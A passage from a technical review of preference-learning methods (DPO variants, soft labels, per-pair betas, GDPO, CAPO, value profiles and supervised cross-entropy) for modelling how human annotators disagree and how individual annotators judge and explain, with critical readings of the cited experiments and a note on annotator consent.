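This changes how hard each pair pushes, but not where it pushes to. For any share above one half, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the optimum for the item with two votes out of three is 100% "toxic". That is even further from the annotators than 1,024 to 1. Evenly split items get no help either. If the reference model gives "toxic" 90% on a post that divides people 50/50, geometric averaging ignores the pair. (The soft-label loss doesn't correct this case either, because an even preference means keeping the reference model's odds.)

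The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a Google model whose size isn't public, with further runs on Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The data included Reddit summaries, chatbot replies and plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained PaLM model's answer to one from the much larger PaLM 2-L.

| Data | SFT | DPO | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
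|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful replies | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless replies | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the clearest pairs | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging beat DPO by 2 to 3 points throughout. Soft labels did worst, relative to DPO, where the data contained no clear preferences.

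These experiments used no human annotators. The soft label was the probability that PaLM 2-L gave to picking the first of two answers, averaged over both orders, so the "share" is one model's confidence. The same model then judged the results, so the win rates measure how well each method's outputs match the preferences of the model that supplied its labels.

The paper's explanation for the poor results of soft labels is encouraging for annotation. Soft labels were the best of the three methods at predicting which of two answers the labelling model would prefer. They also fitted the data most accurately in a toy problem with 100 possible answers, where many training examples came from a low-reward region. The model trained with soft labels favoured that region, while DPO and geometric averaging moved towards higher rewards. In the main experiments, each model always wrote its most likely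 answer, so an accurate copy of a flawed distribution scored badly. A model meant to reproduce annotators' judgements should copy the distribution of those judgements, including its flaws.

### Offsets and per-pair weights

Other methods use the strength of a preference, which differs from agreement. Given two summaries, one annotator may strongly prefer the first while everyone else prefers the second, or all the annotators may slightly prefer the first.

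Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, require a larger lead for stronger preferences. They subtract an offset from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log\big(\text{score}(y_w)-\text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

With α at 1 and scores from 1 to 7, a one-point gap gives an offset of 0, which is ordinary DPO, and a six-point gap gives an offset of 1.79. At the start of training, the update for the six-point gap has a weight of 6/7 instead of 1/2, but this weight shrinks later. The offset does not limit how large the preferred answer's lead can grow, so with enough training the model can become nearly certain even when the preference is weak.

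Only one of the three tests of the offset version of DPO used human scores. In that test, a 6-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts from pairs of summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the offset version's summaries with those from ordinary DPO on 100 posts, at five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts, chance can move each figure by about 5 points, so only the 62% stands out from an even split.

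The stronger results came from the tests where a classifier supplied the scores. When a 2.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs to write less toxic text, using an offset cut its toxicity almost by half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. Such a large change from 1,000 more pairs is odd and suggests that these runs were sensitive to small changes.

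Another option is to give every pair its own beta. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models rate how large the difference between two answers was and how confident they were in that rating. The method multiplies the two ratings and maps the result to a beta between 0.03 for doubtful pairs and 0.3 for clear ones. Unlike a weight on each pair's loss, beta also changes how quickly the push on the model fades as the margin between the two answers grows.

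The method relies on training ending early. At first, a pair with a beta of 0.3 moves the model ten times as strongly as one with a beta of 0.03, so clear pairs have more effect. At the optimum, however, the model's preferences would be sharpened most on the doubtful pairs, which have the lower beta. If two thirds of people prefer an answer and the data contain both sides in that proportion, a beta of 0.3 changes the odds about 10-fold, while a beta of 0.03 changes them about 10-billion-fold.

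He, Zhou and colleagues trained four models on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written answers. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO, best of three betas | Default per-pair betas | Best per-pair setting | Random betas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% | 6.02% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% | 39.35% |
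| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | – | 31.23% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% | 32.02% |

The default version beat random betas each time, so the models' judgements contain useful information. But the default version never beat DPO with one well-chosen beta. The two wins in the "best setting" column are weak evidence, since that setting is the best of at least nine tried on the same benchmark.

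Doubtful pairs may also need a different loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted a pair as more doubtful when language models gave its two answers closer ratings. When they ran DPO on separate sets of 5,000 pairs, the sets with small gaps between ratings gave the worst results. They therefore ran DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, in order from clear to doubtful, and then SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 most doubtful pairs.

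On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, the score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. The result also depended heavily on the threshold separating clear pairs from doubtful ones. When SFT handled about half of the pairs, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO's.

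An annotation project could borrow the idea of using SFT for disputed items, provided it trains on every annotator's answer, not just the majority's.

The table shows where each method's measure of clarity came from in the experiments.

| Method | What changes for each pair | Source of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels and geometric averaging | Target preference or size of the margin | One language model's confidence |
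| Offset, summaries | Required lead | Human quality scores |
| Offset, sentiment and toxicity | Required lead | Classifiers |
| SP2DPO | Beta | Three language models' judgements |
| Small-margin method | DPO or SFT | Gaps between language models' ratings |

None of them counted how many annotators agreed. The human quality scores come closest, but they measure how much better one summary was, not how many annotators preferred it. A language model's confidence may be a poor substitute for a count of annotators.

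### Group distributional preference optimisation

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead have the model state a view before it writes. They call their method group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), an abbreviation that the paper on geometric averaging also uses for its own method. When asked how well the European Union has responded to climate change, the model first produces a token for a view, such as "very bad job", and then a reply that expresses it. For annotation, the view would be the label and the reply would be the comment.

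The loss has one part for the view *b* and another for the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(b \mid x),\,p^*\big)-\log\pi_\theta(b \mid x)}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l \mid x,b)}_{\text{preference}}$$

The calibration part pulls the model's probabilities for the views towards *p\**, the shares in the group. The preference part is ordinary DPO with the view included in the prompt, which separates preferences that would otherwise conflict. For example, a critical reply is preferred to a favourable one after "very bad job", and the reverse is true after "very good job". Neither pair contains information about how common the two views are.

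The first experiment used survey answers on global issues from people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions and wrote replies for each view. The chosen views followed each country's survey results, and the rejected views were random. Yao, Cai and colleagues applied both DPO and their own method to versions of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia (2.8 billion) that had already been through SFT. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's views and the survey results, averaged over the questions.

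| Country and model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan, Pythia | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa, Pythia | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

This comparison is item by item, which the annotation experiments lacked. In all six cases, DPO left a small model further from the human distribution than SFT had. The distance grew rapidly early in training, so stopping a little sooner would not have helped much.

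The random rejected views are a more likely cause than the conflicting pairs that Yao, Cai and colleagues blame, whose losses they say can cancel out. Conflicting pairs can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also relies on them to learn the shares when the rejected answers come from the model itself. In the survey question about the European Union, 56% of Americans chose "somewhat good job". If the model after SFT matches the survey exactly, the formula for random rejected answers predicts that DPO will raise that 56% to 81% with beta at 1, and to nearly 100% with beta at 0.1. An annotation project that samples its rejected labels from the model would avoid this distortion, so the table may overstate the damage that DPO would do there.

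GDPO's match to the survey results also comes from training the model directly on the survey shares, not really from preference training. When the researchers trained with each part of the loss alone, the calibration part brought the model much closer to the survey results and the preference part didn't. Preference training may help with the second step, writing a reply that expresses the stated view. For the American data, GPT-4o judged that Pythia's replies did this 58% of the time after GDPO, compared with 47% after either SFT or DPO, though about four in ten replies still didn't.

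The low distances should also be treated with caution, because the largest training set has 176,905 examples from only 469 questions. If rewordings of the same question are in both the training and test sets, the model could do well by memorising the shares for each question. Annotation requires predicting how people will divide over a new question, which is much harder.

In the second experiment, the model predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for a film and then wrote a matching review. The chosen answer in each pair was a real Amazon review, and the rejected one was a real review of the same film with a different rating. Across 692 films, GDPO again came closest to the distribution of ratings for both models, and its reviews matched their ratings most often. A film's rating and review are quite similar to an annotator's score and comment, so this is the best sign that the method could carry over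 to annotation.

This method needs explicit labels, with either several per item or some other good estimate of the share of annotators who would choose each label. If a dataset contains unlabelled comments, a person or a classifier would first have to work out what view each comment expresses. Yao, Cai and colleagues also train a separate model for each group.

### Does keeping disagreement help?

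Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), tested DPO using every annotator's rating instead of a majority vote. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training wrote 1,761 replies to gender-related prompts. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Each reply had about three raters, who gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

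A model wrote both replies in each DPO pair, with the better-rated reply used as the chosen answer and the worse-rated one as the rejected answer. The researchers trained seven models with LoRA, six with 1 to 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each trained model's replies from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies.

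| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous replies only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators is a useful signal.

 

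The result for average ratings casts doubt on that. An average keeps no record of who disagreed, yet using it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, and the study found no clear difference between the two. The problem may be majority voting itself, because three raters choosing among five possible ratings often produce no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, the method picks one of them at random, while the average is a sensible 2.7. The amount of data also varied, from 5,475 toxicity ratings when all were kept to 1,761 with majority voting and roughly 260 when raters had to be unanimous.

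Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from matching a label distribution. These models learned to write replies, and a model that never writes anything toxic gets the best possible score. Such a model could be useless at predicting that 60% of people would call a given reply toxic. The study shows that how a project combines ratings strongly affects DPO, but it doesn't show which way best reproduces the annotators' judgements.

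The same caution applies to the results for separate groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic replies (by 0.035) than models trained on men's. But within each group used for training, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, so training one model per group would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

### Collecting ratings or comparisons

Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary one, so the five-point reduction was 22% larger than the binary reduction. Annotators used only the five-point scale. The researchers derived the shorter scales by merging those ratings, and dropped the neutral ones for the binary version. The 22% therefore measures the effect of discarding detail already collected. Annotators who see only "toxic" and "not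 toxic" might answer differently.

Ratings have a clear advantage over comparisons for an annotation project because they show how much better one answer is, as well as which is better. A comparison shows only the order, so if annotators prefer reply A to reply B, both may be toxic or neither. Ratings also directly give a label distribution for each item. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models trained on five-point ratings were better than those trained on comparisons, with similar agreement between raters.

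The main weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. Many avoid the ends, and a strict annotator's 3 may mean the same as a lenient one's 4. This matters when a project turns ratings into preference pairs. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each person rated five replies drawn at random from 1,761, so different people will usually have rated the two replies in a pair. Some pairs will therefore reflect which reply had the stricter raters rather than which was better. Having the same person rate both replies, or asking for a direct comparison, removes most of this problem.

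Comparisons make more sense for written comments, where almost every text is unique and there is no way to count the share of annotators who gave each one. Several people can compare the same two comments, and the share who prefer each one is a real soft label. Whichever format a project uses, it should store every answer with an identifier for the annotator.

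## Can a model learn how one annotator judges and explains?

If a project stores an annotator identifier with every annotation, it can train a model to imitate one annotator instead of the whole group. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen and colleagues do this with a DPO method called cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO). The chosen answer is one annotator's label and explanation, and the rejected answer is another annotator's for the same item, though neither counts as wrong.

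They tested it on VariErr and on the paraphrase dataset that contains the two alien questions, which uses scores from −5 to 5. Each dataset has four annotators, who explained every judgement.

### Do annotators have stable habits?

Imitating one annotator only makes sense if annotators differ in consistent ways. Some differences in VariErr are easy to see. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, another favoured "It is not clear whether", a third used "could" and "maybe" to allow for several readings, and the fourth often wrote just "Irrelevant".

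To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name the annotator from the embedding of an annotation. Explanations of the same item share much of their content, which hides the habits. When the embedding covered the item, label and explanation together, the classifier was right 41.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They then embedded the item alone ($e_0$) and the label with its explanation ($e_2$), and removed from $e_2$ the part that points in the same direction as $e_0$:

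$$e = e_2-(e_2\cdot e_0)\,e_0$$

After rescaling to length 1, this version identified the annotator from one explanation 57.3% of the time. Averaging the embeddings of several annotations by the same person helped much more. The content varies from item to item and tends to cancel out, while the person's habits remain. Accuracy was 78.8% with groups of 5, 85.3% with 10 and 96.4% with 50. On the paraphrase data, accuracy was 87.8% for a single explanation and 100% for groups of 10.

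The evidence for the 96.4% is weaker than it seems. Each annotator had only about 230 test annotations, so the 160 groups of 50 overlap heavily. The embedding also includes the label, so the classifier may partly rely on how often someone uses each label. In the paraphrase data, for example, one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs and another gave high scores to 79%.

A separate test used only features of the explanations, such as length and the share of words like "might". In VariErr, the annotator's identity explained 3.9% of the variation in these features on average. When Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled each item's explanations among its annotators, the figure dropped to 0.6%. In the paraphrase data, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. Annotators therefore do have their own habits when writing explanations, but any one explanation shows little of them.

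### How CAPO works

Each annotator gets a separate adapter, which is a set of matrices that LoRA adds to the model. SFT first trains the adapter on that person's annotations alone (about 250 to 280 in VariErr and 300 in the paraphrase data). DPO then continues training the same adapter, with the SFT version as the reference model and beta set to 0.1. VariErr has 425 preference pairs per annotator, so one pass with eight pairs per update makes only about 53 updates.

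The two answers in a VariErr pair must have the same label. Without this rule, an annotator who chooses "neutral" more often than the others would produce many pairs in which "neutral" is preferred to another label. The model could then lower its loss by making "neutral" more likely, without learning anything about how the person explains. In the paraphrase data, the two scores may differ by one point because exact matches are rarer.

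For identical labels, the rule removes the label from the loss completely. The model writes the label before the explanation, so the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum:

$$\log\pi(\text{label},\text{explanation}\mid x)=\log\pi(\text{label}\mid x)+\log\pi(\text{explanation}\mid x,\text{label})$$

When both answers have the same label, the first term cancels and the DPO margin depends only on the explanations. Training can still change which labels the model chooses, but only as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the labels and the explanations.

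This also lets the model learn from items on which annotators agree. In the VariErr training data, 1,736 of the 2,816 possible pairs (62%) have matching labels. Training on labels alone can't use these pairs to tell the annotators apart, but the annotators' explanations may differ greatly.

Chen and colleagues also tried dropping the rule. On VariErr, the label accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.627 to 0.575, even though its output became easier to recognise as the target annotator's. On the paraphrase data, the average error of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 1.47 points to 1.79. One would expect this if the models had started to exaggerate each person's labelling habits.

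### How well does it imitate the right person?

The main comparison used the same two models, with 100 test items and four annotators per dataset, giving 400 outputs for each method. The prompting method in the table gave an untrained model 50 of the annotator's past annotations and a written summary of their habits. For attribution, where guessing would score 0.25, a judge model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) read each output alongside the item's four human annotations, shuffled and unnamed, and picked the most similar one.

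| Model and dataset | Measure | Prompting | SFT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | Label accuracy | 0.545 | 0.638 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | Attribution | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | Label accuracy | 0.412 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | Attribution | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Exact score | 0.415 | 0.450 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Attribution | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
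| Llama-3.2-3B, paraphrase | Exact score | 0.273 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, paraphrase | Attribution | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.530 |

CAPO has the best attribution score in every case, but its lead over SFT is small. For Qwen3 on VariErr, the judge matched 11 more of the 400 outputs to the right annotator after CAPO than after SFT, but the model got four fewer labels right. Its explanations were also no closer in wording to the annotator's own (ROUGE-L was 0.283 after SFT and 0.281 after CAPO).

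The judge is also noisy. CAPO saves several versions of each adapter during training, and Chen and colleagues compared the version they selected with the last one. For Qwen3 on the paraphrase data, the two versions score identically on all six other measures, so they are almost certainly the same adapter, yet their attribution scores are 0.560 and 0.530. That 3-point difference is large compared with a 4.8-point gain over SFT. When Chen and colleagues selected the version with the lowest loss on separate data, Llama's attribution score on VariErr was 0.273, slightly below SFT's.

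However, they repeated the judging with the four human annotations in four different orders, and CAPO equalled or beat SFT in 14 of 16 comparisons. CAPO probably helps a little, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

A much larger model didn't solve the problem. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, prompted with the same kind of examples and summary, had a label accuracy of 0.655 on VariErr, better than either small model. But its attribution score was only 0.283, so a model can evidently do the task well without doing it as one particular person does.

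### The imitation score and the risk of caricature

Since single explanations show so little of a person's habits, Chen and colleagues rely mainly on a measure for groups of 20 outputs. A classifier trained on the human annotations gives the probability that a group comes from annotator *a*. Write *t* for that probability when the model is imitating *a*, *o* when it is imitating the other annotators, and *h* when *a* really wrote the group. The imitation score is

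$$\frac{t-o}{h-o}$$ A score of 0 means that the imitation of *a* looks no more like *a* than the imitations of other people do. A score of 1 means that it is as recognisable as the real annotator.

A second measure, the style distance, compares the explanations on 20 features, including length, punctuation and words like "could". It is the average KL divergence between the human's and the model's distributions of each feature, so a lower value means a closer match.

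| Model and dataset | Imitation, SFT | Imitation, CAPO | Style distance, SFT | Style distance, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | 0.936 | 0.973 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, paraphrase | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.118 | 0.187 |

CAPO raised the imitation score every time. When Chen and colleagues resampled the test items, the gains on the paraphrase data were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017 and 0.024). On VariErr, however, the confidence intervals for SFT and CAPO overlapped widely.

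On the paraphrase data, Llama has the best imitation score in the table, yet its style distance rose by 59%. The two measures can disagree because the classifier gives higher scores to text with features that set one annotator apart from the other three. Exaggerating an annotator's habits can therefore raise the imitation score even as the style moves further from the annotator's own.

The DPO objective favours exaggerating an annotator's habits. Suppose an annotator writes "not clear whether" in 30% of explanations, the others write it in 10%, and the model already matches the annotator's 30% after SFT. The earlier formula for the DPO optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, where *p* now describes the target annotator and *q* the others. If only the phrase differs, the optimal model would use it in 62% of explanations with beta at 1 and almost 100% with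 beta at 0.1. The actual training stopped far short of the optimum, after about 50 small updates, but longer training could make the model overuse phrases that the annotator uses only sometimes.

An imitation score above 1 should be a warning sign of caricature. Several runs with looser pairs exceeded 1, though never by more than 0.008. That small excess offers limited reassurance, because the score cannot go much above 1. The classifier gives the real annotators an average probability of 0.951 on VariErr and 0.991 on the paraphrase data, and since no probability can exceed 1, the highest possible scores are about 1.05 and 1.01. To catch caricature, a project should count how often the model uses each annotator's favourite phrases and compare that with the originals.

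#### What human readers thought

Two people read explanations for 50 VariErr items, written to imitate each of the four annotators. They judged whether each explanation made sense as coming from the annotator it imitated, meaning that it was coherent, fit the item, was compatible with that annotator's real explanation and resembled their style.

| Reader | Prompting | SFT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
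| First | 27.0% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Second | 45.0% | 45.5% | 46.0% |

Each percentage is out of 200 explanations, so CAPO's lead over SFT is four explanations for one reader and one for the other. Chen and colleagues stress that both readers ranked the methods in the same order, but leads this small don't show that people can tell CAPO from SFT. Both readers also rejected more than half of CAPO's explanations.

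One example in the paper shows what an improvement would look like. The context is "He's a bad lot" and the statement is that he is dishonest. The annotator pointed out that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The SFT model wrote that he could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. The CAPO model wrote that he is a bad lot but could be honest or dishonest. Chen and colleagues picked this example, so it doesn't show how often CAPO gets the reasoning right.

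### Describing the annotator in words

Training an adapter for each person requires hundreds of explained annotations from that person. The alternative is to train one model for everyone and give it information about each annotator. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) do this with a short text called a value profile. One language model writes the profile from some of a person's past ratings. A profile might include a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, with 9 billion parameters, learns through SFT to predict ratings from an item and a profile. The researchers tested this second model on people who were not in its training data.

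They measured how useful a description is by how much it lowers the test loss:

$$I(\text{description})=H(\text{no description})-H(\text{description})$$

*H* is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the person's actual rating. On the four larger datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings they summarised. Giving the model the raw ratings worked better than giving it the profiles. Demographic details such as age and gender added little, except on political opinions, where party leanings are very informative.

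Value profiles did much worse in the CAPO experiments. With a profile alone, Qwen3 had an imitation score of −0.348 on VariErr, so its imitations of other annotators resembled the target more than its imitation of the target did. One likely reason is that Sorensen and colleagues trained the model that reads the profiles, whereas Chen and colleagues only prompted theirs. Another is that the small models wrote poor profiles. Llama-3.2-3B described all four VariErr annotators as giving concise explanations, although one wrote the longest in the dataset and another often wrote a single word.

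One clear advantage of profiles over adapters is that people can read them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that annotators could correct profiles that misrepresent them. They also found that, on the toxicity data, sorting people into just two groups, each with its own profile, kept 60% of the information in the raw ratings. On hate speech and moral judgements, even eight groups lost much of it.

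### Inferring a hidden type from preferences

The description can also be a list of numbers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from the problem of hidden context, where a single reward model averages over people with different standards. Their method has an encoder that reads a few comparisons by one person, *D*, and produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid D)$ over a vector *z*. A reward model then scores answers for that person using *z*. Training maximises

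$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's preferences. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps *q* close to a standard bell curve, *p(z)*, which limits overfitting. Nobody has to define the types of people in advance.

The tests on text used artificial users rather than real people with different tastes. Poddar and colleagues built two types of user from existing ratings, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest answer, and kept mainly the pairs of answers on which they disagree. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 predicted their choices correctly 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, while the new method reached 74.8%. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 47.2% and 76.4%. With four types of user,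 the gain was smaller, as accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.5%.

Even this can fail. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the tests with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone the same vector at every λ they tried. The method therefore acted as a single reward model for all users, and its accuracy with the larger model was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary reward model. This can happen because ignoring the user brings the KL penalty to 0, and the model can often predict which answer most people prefer from the text of the two answers alone.

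To fix this, they create an artificial opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of that user's pairs, and train the encoder to give the two users opposite vectors. Together with changes to the encoder and reward model, this raised accuracy to 62.2%. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a more basic failure in two simulated control tasks, where the original encoder began to output invalid numbers.

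These methods predict which of two texts someone will prefer. That is enough when the annotation is a comparison, but the reward model doesn't write labels or explanations. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to writing. It turns a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a small network turns those into a prefix for Llama-3-8B, whose weights never change. Part of the training is DPO on pairs of explanations that are similar in length but argue opposite sides. This pairing is almost the reverse of CAPO's rule, and it teaches the model which side a person takes more than how that person argues.

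The test of free-text answers covered 686 people whom the model had not seen. The answers matched the person's actual side 1.2 points more often than when the model used the population's average numbers. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for people who held the majority view on a question, which implies a gain of roughly 6 points for those in the minority.

Prompting with a description of the person produced a different kind of caricature. The model repeated the person's general beliefs about the world, regardless of the question, in 77.6% of the prompted texts, compared with 0.9% of the texts generated with the inferred numbers.

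### Four annotators, and then many

Both CAPO datasets have only four annotators, and the same four people appear in training and testing. Telling them apart is much easier than distinguishing four hundred people, some of whom will write almost identically. With a larger pool, a rejected explanation chosen at random may come from another annotator who writes so differently from the target that the model learns only an obvious difference in style, or so similarly that DPO makes the target's own habits less likely. Chen and colleagues suggest picking rejected explanations that are moderately different from the chosen one, but haven't tested this.

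Storing a separate adapter for each annotator is practical. At the settings they used, an adapter for Qwen3-4B has about 66 million weights and takes up roughly 130 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so adapters for a thousand annotators would fit on an ordinary disk. Collecting a few hundred annotations with explanations from each of those people would be far more expensive.

A single shared adapter, with the annotator's number in the prompt, would avoid training and storing a separate adapter for each annotator. But on VariErr, sharing lowered the imitation score after SFT from 0.859 to 0.308 for Qwen3 and from 0.946 to 0.048 for Llama. Llama's label accuracy rose from 0.512 to 0.575, probably because the adapter learned from four people's annotations instead of one's. A shared adapter may therefore be the better choice for a project that needs only labels.

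A new annotator has no adapter, so the obvious stopgap is to prompt the model with a few dozen examples. Choosing the questions carefully can also help. Xu and colleagues got 94% of the benefit of a 131-question survey from only about 8 of its questions. Their result is for multiple-choice answers, and nobody knows which questions would best reveal how someone explains their judgements.

Consent deserves more attention than storage. If 50 explanations are enough to pick out one of four annotators, removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous to anyone who has other writing by the same people. Chen and colleagues say that annotator-specific models require consent and should not be used to infer private traits. An inferred profile carries a similar risk because it is a guess about values the person may never have agreed to reveal. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with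 Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) offers a partial technical solution by estimating each person's vector locally, in a federated system that does not need to pool everyone's data.

CAPO makes it hard to remove an annotator's data fully if they later withdraw consent. Deleting that person's adapter is easy, but their annotations also served as rejected answers in training everyone else's adapters, so the project would have to retrain all of those.

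## Would supervised training on human labels work better?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would probably work better for labels. Using every annotator's label trains the model towards the share of annotators who chose each one, and it needs no rejected answers, reference model or beta. It is less clear whether SFT would work better for written comments.

### A loss with the right target

Averaged over annotators, the SFT loss is called cross-entropy. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post "toxic", 40% call it "harmless", and the model gives "toxic" a probability of *q*. The average loss is

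$$L(q)=-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss, $-0.6/q+0.4/(1-q)$, is 0 only when *q*, the probability the model gives "toxic", is 0.6. The loss is lowest there, at 0.673, and rises to 0.693 when *q* is 0.5 and to 1.229 when *q* is 0.95.

The same is true for any number of labels. With *p* for the human shares and *q* for the model's probabilities,

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

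The first term on the right depends only on the annotators, so the loss is lowest when the KL term is 0, which happens when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.

Training can use either the shares (soft labels) or one person's label at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two and gives their gradients with respect to the label scores. The gradient is $q-p$ for soft labels and $q-e_y$ for a single label *y*, where $e_y$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. Suppose 60% of the human labels are "toxic" and the model gives "toxic" 95%. Each "toxic" label then raises the score for "toxic" by 0.05, and each other label lowers it by 0.95. On average the score falls by 0.35, the difference between 95% and 60%. Once the model reaches 60%, the changes cancel out on average, whereas DPO with a beta of 0.1 can move a model from 50% to 98%.

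### Few labels and too much training

Supervised training can only fit a model to the labels collected. If five people label a post and the true split is 60/40, their split differs from the true one by an average total variation distance of 0.17. With one label per post, the average is 0.48. A network that memorises its training items reproduces these sampling errors, so with one label per item it learns to put all its probability on that label.

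The number of passes over the data therefore matters. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, point out that cross-entropy on sampled answers gives a well-calibrated estimate of the distribution when the model makes at most one pass. With more passes, the model can memorise individual labels.

Another option is to get more information from each annotator. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), a study of image labelling, each person gave soft labels instead of single categories. This helped consistently when each image had few annotators, but it is less clear that it works better than spending the same time collecting single labels from more people.

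A model can also be miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often people choose each label. When a calibrated model gives labels a probability of 70%, people choose those labels about 70% of the time. But a model can be calibrated over a whole dataset and still be wrong about every item. Suppose everyone calls one half of the posts toxic, and 20% of people call the other half toxic. A model that gives every post a 60% chance of being called toxic is perfectly calibrated, but wrong about each post. Cross-entropy on new items does reveal the problem, because it is 0.67 for this model and 0.25 for one that gives the true shares.

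More complex methods for learning from annotator disagreement may not be worth the extra effort. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive 2025 comparison in which training on soft labels, or on each annotator's label separately, beat more complex methods.

### Training on survey shares

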